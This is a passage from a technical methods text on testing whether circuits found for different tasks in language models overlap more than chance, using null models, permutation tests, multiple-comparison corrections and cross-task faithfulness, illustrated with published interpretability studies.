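$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised models that score at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

The score in that proposal measures how well an explanation fits the model. Our adaptation would test overlap by replacing this score with the IoU between two tasks' circuits. With 99 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

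A floor from a randomised model would include overlap that comes from the architecture and the scoring method, such as a tendency to give MLP blocks high scores. It would exclude overlap from heads that training has made useful for many tasks, so it would usually be lower than a floor from control tasks. The circuits would need a fixed size, because a randomised model has no task performance for a faithfulness target to preserve.

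*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain their own answers, shuffles the labels in its training data and refits its estimate to see whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. For circuits, a researcher could pair each prompt with the answer to a different prompt and rerun discovery. The prompts would keep their format and the model would keep its general-purpose heads, but the score would no longer reward the right answer. Overlap between the circuits found for two shuffled tasks would then estimate how much of the original overlap comes from the prompts and the method.

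## Testing overlap among many tasks

With six or more tasks, researchers can ask questions such as whether every task relies on the same core of components, or whether related tasks form a group. They cannot answer these questions with a hypergeometric test on one pair of circuits, and running the test on every pair creates other problems.

### Components common to every circuit

Suppose a model has *N* components and *T* tasks, and the circuit for task *t* has $a_t$ members. Under the uniform null, a given component enters all *T* circuits with probability $\prod_t a_t/N$, so the expected number of components common to every circuit is

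$$E = N\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{a_t}{N}$$

Each extra circuit multiplies this number by a small fraction. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 components (672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks), and the EAP-IG circuits that Li and Subramani found in it contain 58 components on average. The table shows the uniform null's predictions for circuits of that size (own calculations).

| Number of circuits | Expected common components | Ratio to chance if they share just one |
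|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 370 |
| 6 | 0.00023 | 4,400 |

The ratio of observed overlap to the overlap expected by chance depends more on the number of tasks than on how much their circuits share. One shared component is less overlap than chance predicts for two circuits, but 4,400 times as much as chance predicts for six. When many tasks are compared, almost any common component will make the ratio very large.

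Researchers can calculate the exact p-value by applying the hypergeometric distribution repeatedly, adding one circuit at a time. At each step, they treat the components shared by all the circuits so far as the first circuit in the formula, and the next circuit as the second. They do this for each possible number of shared components, weight each result by the probability of that number, and add the results to get the distribution for the larger set of circuits. *Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2015) presents a theory and a software package, SuperExactTest, for calculating these probabilities exactly.

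### Seventeen components in Llama-3.2-3B

Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to all six of their task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. The counts below for each circuit are reconstructed from the average sizes and percentages in their appendix.

| Task | Heads (of 672) | MLP blocks (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 29 | 28 |
| ARC Challenge | 39 | 16 |
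| ARC Easy | 37 | 19 |
| Logical expressions | 46 | 16 |
| IOI | 39 | 21 |
| CopyColors | 40 | 20 |

Under the uniform null, these circuits would have 0.00023 components in common, so 17 is about 73,000 times chance. Much of that ratio comes from mixing two types of component. If we draw each circuit's MLP blocks at random from the 28 in the model, the expected number common to all six is

$$28 \times \frac{28}{28}\times\frac{16}{28}\times\frac{19}{28}\times\frac{16}{28}\times\frac{21}{28}\times\frac{20}{28} = 3.3$$

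The 14 common blocks are then only about four times chance (own calculations).

The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of blocks in each circuit. Five of the six circuits have only 16 to 21 of the 28 blocks, so the probability of 14 or more blocks being common to all six by chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If every circuit had 25 blocks, about 14 would be common by chance (own calculations). No more than 16 common blocks were possible, because two of the circuits have only 16. The circuits therefore contain nearly the same blocks, and a general tendency to include MLP blocks can't explain that. Either these particular blocks are needed for every task, or EAP-IG gives them high scores whatever the task.

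The ratio is far larger for the three heads. Chance predicts 0.00002 common heads, so three is about 140,000 times chance (own calculation). Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attended from the last position. Head 4.10 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink. Head 15.18 sent 74% to the body, often to the most important words, such as the names in IOI and the digits in addition. Head 9.21 divided its attention between the marker and the body. These patterns don't suggest that addition and science questions share an algorithm.

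An intersection of all circuits also depends heavily on the least typical task. Adding a task can only shrink the intersection, and a component that appears in five of six circuits is excluded. Researchers can avoid this by counting how many circuits each component appears in. For six circuits of 58 components each, fewer than one component is expected to appear in four or more circuits under the uniform null (own calculation).

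### Language tasks and reasoning tasks

Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network that handles words and grammar but not reasoning. In a 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in language models. If it existed, circuits for "formal" tasks, which concern the form of language, should overlap with each other but not with circuits for "functional" tasks, which use language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation.

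The five formal tasks were:

- subject–verb agreement
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun
- choosing between "never" and "ever", which needs an earlier word such as "no"
- naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower")
- forming singulars and plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults")

The five functional tasks were IOI, Colored Objects, tracking objects in boxes, Greater-Than and naming a country's capital. The researchers also included the reverse of the capital task, which brought the comparison to 11 circuits and 55 pairs.

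The study tested five models (Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B) on 500 examples per task. It used EAP-IG to find the smallest edge circuit with 85% faithfulness for each task in each model, then averaged the results over the models.

| Pairs of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
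| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit runs |

The median IoU over all pairs was 0.11. The two capital tasks had an IoU of 0.43, but they are nearly the same task. Formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional ones, and Hanna and colleagues concluded that the models have no single region for formal language tasks.

#### Chance and the shared edges

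Hanna and colleagues point out that the significance of these overlaps depends on how we model a random circuit. They tested only the uniform null, under which nearly all the overlaps were higher than chance. This test is easy to pass because even a tiny overlap is significant in a model with as many edges as Llama-3 8B, which has about 1.6 million (own calculation).

Hanna and colleagues also examined the edges that belonged to every circuit. Nearly all of these connected MLP blocks, and they spanned the full depth of the models. Every MLP block was in every circuit. They call this shared structure an "MLP backbone" and consider it the main cause of overlap. Removing it shrank the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

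These figures are hard to reconcile. If at least half of each circuit's edges were common to all the circuits, every pair would have an IoU of at least 0.33 (own calculation). The researchers may have removed a wider set of edges, such as all those between MLP blocks. In that case, the small fall in IoU doesn't measure how much of the overlap came from edges that every task needs.

The overlap might also have arisen because the functional tasks are written in English. To check, the researchers found circuits in Llama-3 8B for symbolic arithmetic and for repeating the last of four random tokens. These circuits still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the circuits for the formal tasks, so a shared need to process English sentences is not the main cause.

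#### A clearer division in cross-task faithfulness

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks better than overlap did. Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by how similar their patterns of scores were. With IoU, the clusters mixed formal and functional tasks, putting category naming in a cluster with IOI, Colored Objects and box tracking, for example. With cross-task faithfulness, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster, and they did so again when the researchers built circuits from components or single neurons.

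Kisako and colleagues found the same contrast in their ten language and arithmetic tasks. IoU was low for most pairs of tasks, while cross-task faithfulness varied more clearly with the type of task. The clusters based on faithfulness were fairly similar across their five models. When they grouped each model's tasks into two to six clusters, agreement between models averaged 0.45 to 0.63 on the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

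### Dependence between pairs

Ten circuits form 45 pairs, but the 45 overlaps are not independent, because each circuit is in nine of the pairs. If the discovery method finds a poor circuit for one task, all nine of that circuit's overlaps will probably be too low. An unusually large circuit also affects all nine of its overlaps.

Suppose each overlap is an average level plus a random contribution from each of the two tasks and one from the pair itself, all with the same variance. The mean of the 45 overlaps is then as precise as the mean of about seven independent measurements. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent would be too small by a factor of 2.5 (own calculations). An ordinary *t*-test comparing formal pairs with mixed pairs also treats them as independent, so its p-values would be too small.

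Averaging over five models reduces noise in each circuit, but the tasks and prompts stay the same, so any peculiarity of a task still affects every pair that includes it.

### Permuting task labels

The dependence between pairs can be accounted for by shuffling the group labels among the tasks, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* did with its domains. Each task keeps all its overlaps, so the dependence is the same in every shuffle. For each labelling, the mean overlap between groups is subtracted from the mean overlap within groups. The p-value is the share of labellings for which this difference is at least as large as it is with the real labels.

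The number of tasks limits how small the p-value can be. There are 252 ways to choose five tasks out of ten, but swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the difference, so there are only 126 distinct splits. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008. With three tasks in each group there are only ten splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

This limit applies to Li and Subramani's six tasks, three of which are multiple-choice questions. The lowest p-value this test could give in any one model is 0.1. A test of the narrower claim that the multiple-choice tasks overlap more with each other would have 20 distinct labellings, so its p-value could be as low as 0.05.

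Hanna and colleagues did not test their groups in this way, but a rough version of the test is possible with their clustering result. A tree of 11 tasks can contain at most two separate clusters of five. There are 462 ways to choose five tasks from 11, so the chance that five tasks labelled "formal" at random would exactly match a cluster is at most 2/462, or 0.004. Counting the two capital tasks as one raises the limit to 2/252, or 0.008 (own calculations). It is therefore unlikely that the labels match the grouping in cross-task faithfulness by chance.

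*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* made a much stronger test possible by using 46 tasks across language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the most important neurons for two tasks had an average IoU of 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. The permutation test gave a p-value below 0.0001.

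A small p-value from this test shows that the groups differ, but not why. The test assumes that tasks are interchangeable apart from their labels, but some of these tasks are closely related. Formal reasoning contains 20 of the 46 tasks and 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs (own calculation). Its nine arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of sum written in symbols and in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, with two worked examples before the question. Similar tasks and prompt formats could therefore explain some of the difference.

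Two results partly address this objection. First, overlap was higher within domains for each domain separately, not just for formal reasoning. Second, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the language tasks were separate from all the others, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. If templates alone produced the groups, they should probably have appeared in GPT-2 too. A stricter test would shuffle whole families of closely related tasks between domains.

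### Correcting for many comparisons

A label permutation test checks one claim about groups. To find out which pairs overlap, researchers run a separate test for each pair, and some will appear significant by chance. With 55 pairs and a threshold of 0.05, we would expect about three false positives even if no pair overlapped more than it would by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of 55 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0009. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 55, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by 54, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the tests depend on each other.

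The Bonferroni and Holm corrections give different results for the GPT-2 Medium circuits. Five pairs among IOI, Colored Objects, Greater-Than and World Capitals have published overlaps. Under the uniform null, four of these pairs have p-values of 0.002 or less, and Greater-Than with IOI has a p-value of 0.02. This last pair fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 but passes under Holm's method, which tests it against 0.05 once the other four have passed (own calculations).

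Researchers who only want a list of promising pairs can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs they report. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, they sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/*m*, and report that pair and every pair before it.

Very strict thresholds also require more computation. Forty-six tasks form 1,035 pairs, and a permutation test on each pair would need at least 20,699 shuffles for its p-value to be low enough to meet the Bonferroni threshold (own calculation). These corrections also don't solve the problem of an unsuitable null model.

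### Randomising the whole table

With many tasks, researchers can build a more suitable null model from the circuits themselves. They make a table with a row for each task and a column for each component, entering 1 if the component belongs to that task's circuit and 0 if it does not. Each row total is the size of a circuit, and each column total is the number of circuits that contain that component. A fixed-totals null randomises the entries while keeping every row and column total the same.

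Ecologists use the same kind of table to record which species live on which islands. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (2023) explains that the number of islands a species occupies can reflect many traits at once, such as how well it spreads and how specialised its needs are. Similarly, the number of circuits a component appears in reflects everything that makes it generally useful or likely to score highly, including a large output norm. *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* (2014) recommends keeping both sets of totals in most studies of which species occur together.

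The usual way to randomise the table is an algorithm called Curveball. It picks two tasks at random and sets aside the components that belong to only one of their circuits. It then shuffles these components and divides them between the two tasks, giving each task as many as it had before. After many such trades, the table is close to random, but its row and column totals are unchanged.

#### An example with four tasks

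Suppose that a model has 100 components and four tasks have circuits of six components each.

| Task | Components 1–3 | Components 4–6 | Components 7–9 | The other 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | in | out | out |
| B | in | in | out | out |
| C | in | out | in | out |
| D | in | out | in | out |

All four tasks use components 1–3. Tasks A and B also share three others, while tasks A and C share nothing else. Under the uniform null, any pair would share 0.36 components on average. The three components that tasks A and C share give a p-value of 0.002, so even this pair would be significant in a pairwise test.

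The fixed-totals null predicts that every pair shares four components, but tasks A and B share six and tasks A and C share three. A and B share all six of their components in 20 of the 1,860 ways to fill in components 4–9 without changing a total, so the p-value for that pair is 0.011 (own calculations). The fixed-totals null therefore distinguishes A and B, which have a special connection, from A and C, which share only the components that every task uses.

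The same randomised tables can correct for testing all six pairs. For each table, the researcher records the largest overlap between any two tasks, then compares the real overlap with these maximums. In 60 of the 1,860 tables, some pair shares all six components, so the corrected p-value is 0.032 (own calculation). This method allows for dependence between pairs because each randomised table has the same dependence. If circuits differ in size, researchers should first rescale each pair's overlap by its mean and standard deviation over the randomised tables. They can also use the tables to test larger groups, for example by counting the components that three multiple-choice tasks share.

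#### What the totals hold fixed

A fixed-totals null cannot test whether tasks overlap more than chance *on average*. If component *i* enters $c_i$ circuits, it adds one shared component to each of $c_i(c_i-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} k = \sum_i \frac{c_i(c_i-1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the column totals, so every randomised table has the same total overlap. The test can therefore show only that some pairs of circuits overlap more than expected and others less. The number of components common to all circuits is also fixed, so this null cannot be used to test whether Li and Subramani's 17 shared components exceed what chance would produce. With only two circuits, the column totals completely determine the overlap, so the test cannot be used at all.

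The Narcissus objection applies here too, because the column totals come from the circuits under test. It is strongest when there are few tasks or when most of them share the mechanism in question. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) also argues that keeping more totals fixed does not make a null model the "ground truth", because every null model is a hypothesis.

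Researchers also need to check that the shuffling has run long enough. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), which applied Curveball to bibliographic records, ran four separate chains of trades, each starting from the real table. It discarded the first 50 sweeps of each chain, where a sweep attempts as many trades as there are records to exchange. It then saved one table every ten sweeps until it had 10,000 per chain. About 63% of trades changed the table.

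That study also made trades only between records from the same year. A similar restriction for circuits would randomise attention heads and MLP blocks separately, so that each circuit kept the same number of each. Otherwise, trades could give one task's circuit most of the MLP blocks and leave another's with almost none, which discovery methods such as EAP-IG are unlikely to produce.

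## What above-chance overlap shows about shared mechanisms

Researchers who conclude from overlap that two tasks share a mechanism rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The two circuits overlap more than a null model predicts.
2. The null model accounts for every source of overlap except a shared mechanism.
3. The shared components do the same work in both tasks.
4. Therefore, the tasks share a mechanism.

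A p-value or a chance-corrected overlap supports only the first premise. The other two need different evidence.

### Testing the premises

Circuits overlap more than the uniform null predicts in almost every comparison. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, ranging from subject–verb agreement to naming the country of a capital city. Nearly every pair had significant overlap (p < 0.01), so significant overlap is weak evidence that two tasks are related.

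The premise about the null model is harder to establish because nobody has a complete list of the sources of overlap, so control tasks provide the most convincing null. Without them, even heavy overlap can be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's component circuit often impaired performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit.

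An overlap count doesn't show whether the shared components perform the same function in both tasks. Li and Subramani point out that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks can use different features of the same head or MLP block. For example, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found heads that serve both factual and opinion tasks but write in nearly unrelated directions for the two.

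A circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail. Hanna and colleagues used the older edge attribution patching method to find a circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manually discovered IOI circuit but had 0% faithfulness. The method's circuits for subject–verb agreement also had no faithfulness until they included about 1,000 edges, partly because the method missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

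Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may be too strong, because two tasks can connect the same components differently, as in the earlier four-head example. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the IoU over components was well above the IoU over edges across all pairs of tasks, which suggests that the tasks share components but connect them in partly different ways. It would then be safer to conclude that the tasks share some of a mechanism than that they share a mechanism.

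### Overlap as a likelihood ratio

A p-value depends only on the null model. To judge whether two tasks share a mechanism, researchers also need to know how likely the overlap would be if they did. The likelihood ratio compares the two probabilities:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{overlap} \mid \text{shared mechanism})}{P(\text{overlap} \mid \text{no shared mechanism})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed overlap if two tasks share a mechanism, divided by its probability if they don't. Multiplying the odds of a shared mechanism before seeing the overlap by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however small the p-value is.

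Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and each task's circuit contains 50 of them. Under the uniform null, two circuits would share 2.5 components on average. But unrelated tasks in this model share 16 on average, because they all use some general-purpose components. Tasks with a common mechanism share 22 on average. In both groups, the number of shared components is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. Before comparing any circuits, the researcher thinks one in five pairs of tasks shares a mechanism. The table shows what three possible results would mean (own calculations).

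| Shared components | p-value, uniform null | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07 | 2% |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 | 27% |
| 28 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 29 | 88% |

An overlap of 20 components is eight times what the uniform null predicts, but it raises the probability of a shared mechanism only from 20% to 27%, because unrelated tasks overlap nearly as much. An overlap of 12 also has a tiny p-value under the same null, but it lowers the probability of a shared mechanism.

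Hanna and colleagues' results show the same problem in a real model. Most of their task pairs had significant overlap, but most of the circuits could not perform each other's tasks. If nearly all pairs pass the significance test whether or not their circuits are interchangeable, the likelihood ratio for passing it is close to 1.

To estimate the ratio, researchers need two sets of reference pairs from the same model, with circuits of similar size. Unrelated control tasks can supply the denominator. The numerator is harder to estimate because researchers need evidence other than overlap that the circuits in each pair share a mechanism. They can instead compare circuits from repeated discovery runs on one task, but these probably overlap more than circuits for two different tasks would.

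### Running one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness applies the earlier faithfulness formula to one task's circuit running alone on another task. Let $F_{1\to 2}$ be the score of task 1's circuit on task 2. Hanna and colleagues also adjusted this score for the faithfulness of task 2's own circuit, which was at least 0.85. Swapping the tasks gives a second score, $F_{2\to 1}$, which can be very different from the first.

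A 2024 study was an early test of whether overlap predicts cross-task faithfulness. To make sure that some circuits would transfer, it included close variants of two tasks: Greater-Than with years, prices and plain lists of numbers, and the capital task in both directions. The correlation between overlap and cross-task faithfulness was 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. A linear fit on component overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness.

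The close variants probably account for much of this correlation. They make up only four of the 36 pairs (own count), but they had high overlap and high faithfulness, while most other pairs had low overlap and almost no faithfulness. Two clusters like these can produce a high correlation even if overlap and faithfulness are uncorrelated within each cluster.

Pairs with intermediate overlap were less predictable. The circuits for Capital–Country and Hypernymy, a task in which the model names a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"), had a component IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit scored only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The circuits for the price and list versions of Greater-Than had a similar IoU, 0.64, but each did well on the other's task.

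IoU is symmetric, so it cannot predict which of two circuits will do better on the other's task. Two equal-sized circuits that share 73% of their components have an IoU of 0.58, as do a 58-component circuit and a 100-component circuit that contains it (own calculation). In the second case, we would expect the larger circuit to do better on the smaller one's task than the smaller does on the larger one's. The Hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others and had moderate faithfulness on subject–verb agreement and a pronoun task. Hanna and colleagues tried recall, an asymmetric measure, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as Greater-Than and Hypernymy.

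Circuit size also affects cross-task faithfulness. If a circuit included the whole model, it would score 1 on every task, so a large circuit that transfers well may just contain many mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* notes that one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. Circuits in that study often failed even on variants of their own task, so researchers should compare poor transfer between two tasks with transfer between variants of one task.

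The method of ablation also affects how well a circuit appears to perform. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the chosen edges, with source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one chosen edge. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested this way can appear to perform another task by using connections outside the circuit.

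Even with these problems, cross-task faithfulness is better evidence than overlap because it tests what the shared parts can do. In the later comparison of formal and functional language tasks, cross-task faithfulness separated the two groups of tasks, but IoU did not.

### Why low overlap does not establish separate mechanisms

Chen and colleagues used the overlap penalty described earlier to find pairs of circuits that perform the same task but share few edges. Across nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, the edge IoU was between 4.1% and 11.0%, and the component IoU was between 49% and 93%. For seven of the tasks, the component IoU was at most 67%. Much of the component overlap was unavoidable because the circuits had so many components.

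Circuit comparisons don't ordinarily penalise overlap. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and changed only the random seed, the edge IoU rose to between 18.5% and 26.4%. This range is a better guide to what repeated discovery would normally find with this method. The lower figures, obtained with the penalty, show that circuits for one task can be almost disjoint.

A few shared edges may also account for most of a circuit's accuracy. Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times for IOI. The circuits had 7,382 distinct edges among them, and only 11 (0.15%) were in every circuit. Yet an 11-edge core that the researchers obtained by intersecting IOI circuits kept more than 90% accuracy when it ran alone, and three of its edges were enough for 86.7%. These three carry information from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

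This accuracy measure is lenient, since the circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one, and guessing would succeed half the time. The three edges also aren't strictly necessary. When the researchers split IOI into two groups by name order, they found working circuits for each group that avoided all three. Still, circuits with an IoU near zero can share a core that performs most of the task.

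*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar core in circuits for copying rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4B, only 15.4% of the edges found in any condition appeared in all five. But the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The edges unique to one frequency band could not do the task alone, and only 1–2% of them reappeared in all repeated searches. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions helped with words from other bands 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own band. Most of the differences between these circuits therefore seem to be noise from the search process.

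Chen and colleagues conclude that one task has many distinct mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes from similar results that many circuits carry out the same computation. The disagreement is partly about what "mechanism" means. If a mechanism is a particular set of connections, low overlap implies separate mechanisms. But a single task can have several such mechanisms, so separate circuits would not show that two tasks work differently. If a mechanism is a computation, researchers have to test what the circuits do to tell whether they share one.

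#### Swapping parts between circuits

Nikankin and colleagues ran such a test on their text and image circuits. As described earlier, the circuits overlapped little at the question, somewhat more at the answer, and hardly at all at the data (the text or image itself).

They then replaced one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit and measured the hybrid's faithfulness on text prompts. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the results. On their scale, 1 was the faithfulness of the original circuit, and 0 was its faithfulness when random components replaced that part.

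Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the parts that process the data reduced it to the level of random components. The low overlap therefore reflected a difference in function for the data parts but not for the question parts.

Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with different components doing similar work. But the 12% overlap at the question might contain the components that matter most, as with the shared edges in IOI. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by swapping the two parts after removing the components they share.

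#### Transplanting activations

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, transplanted activations between tasks instead of swapping components. They studied tasks that involve moving one or two steps around a cycle, such as the days of the week, the months or the notes of the scale. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found circuits of MLP neurons in one layer for seven of these tasks, with a median IoU of 0.122 between circuits.

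For each pair of tasks, one experiment ran the model on the target task with the neurons in the other task's circuit set to zero. It then gave those neurons the activations they had during the other task. This substitution recovered 0.651 more of the lost performance when both tasks moved the same number of steps in the same direction than when the number or direction differed. The neurons therefore carry information about the movement that affects several tasks, even though the tasks' circuits share few neurons.

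This effect exaggerates how well the matching transplants worked, because a transplant with the wrong movement can push the model towards a wrong answer and widen the gap. Averaged over three controls, including the wrong movement, the advantage of a matching transplant was only 0.252. These figures imply an average advantage of about 0.05 over the other two controls, which used activations from the opposite side of the cycle and random neurons (own calculation). The experiment is stronger evidence that the wrong movement does harm than that the right one repairs the task.

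The low IoU may also understate how many neurons the tasks share. Desai and Pendharkar excluded examples in which zeroing the other task's neurons had little effect. In the remaining examples, those neurons must have contributed to the target task, although most were probably missing from its circuit.

Results like these are a reason to give low overlap less weight. In the earlier example with 1,000 components, an overlap of 12 had a likelihood ratio of 0.07. That calculation assumed that overlap varies little among tasks with a shared mechanism, with a standard deviation of 4. If circuit discovery sometimes finds different components for the same mechanism, and the standard deviation is therefore 8, the ratio becomes 0.38 (own calculation), and the same overlap is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

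### Three interpretations of overlap

#### Reusable building blocks

Overlap may show that models build many abilities from the same parts. Merullo and colleagues' repair of the Colored Objects task supports this interpretation, because heads from the IOI circuit had the effect expected from their role in IOI. Desai and Pendharkar describe a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B used the same 28 neurons to do base-10 addition in several cyclic tasks. In both cases, researchers had identified what the shared parts do.

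Reuse could also help explain why models generalise. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn new tasks from examples in a prompt because they can apply the same operations, such as retrieving an item or linking two items, to unfamiliar material. On this view, the components that many circuits share are worth studying in their own right.

#### General machinery

The same overlap may reveal little about how a model performs any particular task. Most of the components that Li and Subramani found in every circuit were MLP blocks, which plausibly store knowledge and convert words into a form that later layers can use. A model needs these operations both to add numbers and to answer science questions.

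Some methods for correcting a fact in a model change the weights of particular MLP blocks. If many tasks depend on those blocks, the change may affect those tasks too.

The two interpretations are compatible, since a component can be both reusable and uninformative about a given task, but they imply different ablation results. Ablating a specialised building block should damage only the tasks that use it, while ablating general machinery should damage nearly every task. An overlap count for two tasks cannot distinguish these cases.

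#### A screening measure

Researchers can also use overlap to choose which pairs of tasks to study further, without treating it as evidence of a shared mechanism. This only requires that overlap and shared mechanisms tend to occur together, as Hanna and colleagues' correlation of 0.86 suggests.

The earlier example shows how well screening task pairs by overlap might work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs share a mechanism, and the researcher keeps every pair with at least 20 components in common. About 265 pairs pass, and 138 of them share a mechanism. Screening raises the proportion of pairs that share a mechanism from 20% to 52%, but it misses 62 of the 200 that do (own calculations, treating the number of shared components as continuous).

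Screening for above-chance overlap is more useful before detailed interventions than before tests of cross-task faithfulness, because running each circuit on the other tasks takes relatively little compute once researchers have found the circuits. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* notes that overlapping heads could reflect either shared computation or a coincidence in the rankings, so it used path patching to test the connections between heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on flattery had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on judging false statements. The same test required too much compute in a model with 70 billion parameters.

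A screen based on overlap will systematically miss pairs of circuits that share few components but have partly interchangeable functions, such as Nikankin and colleagues' text and image circuits. Researchers can estimate how many such pairs it misses by also testing a random sample of the pairs that fail the screen.
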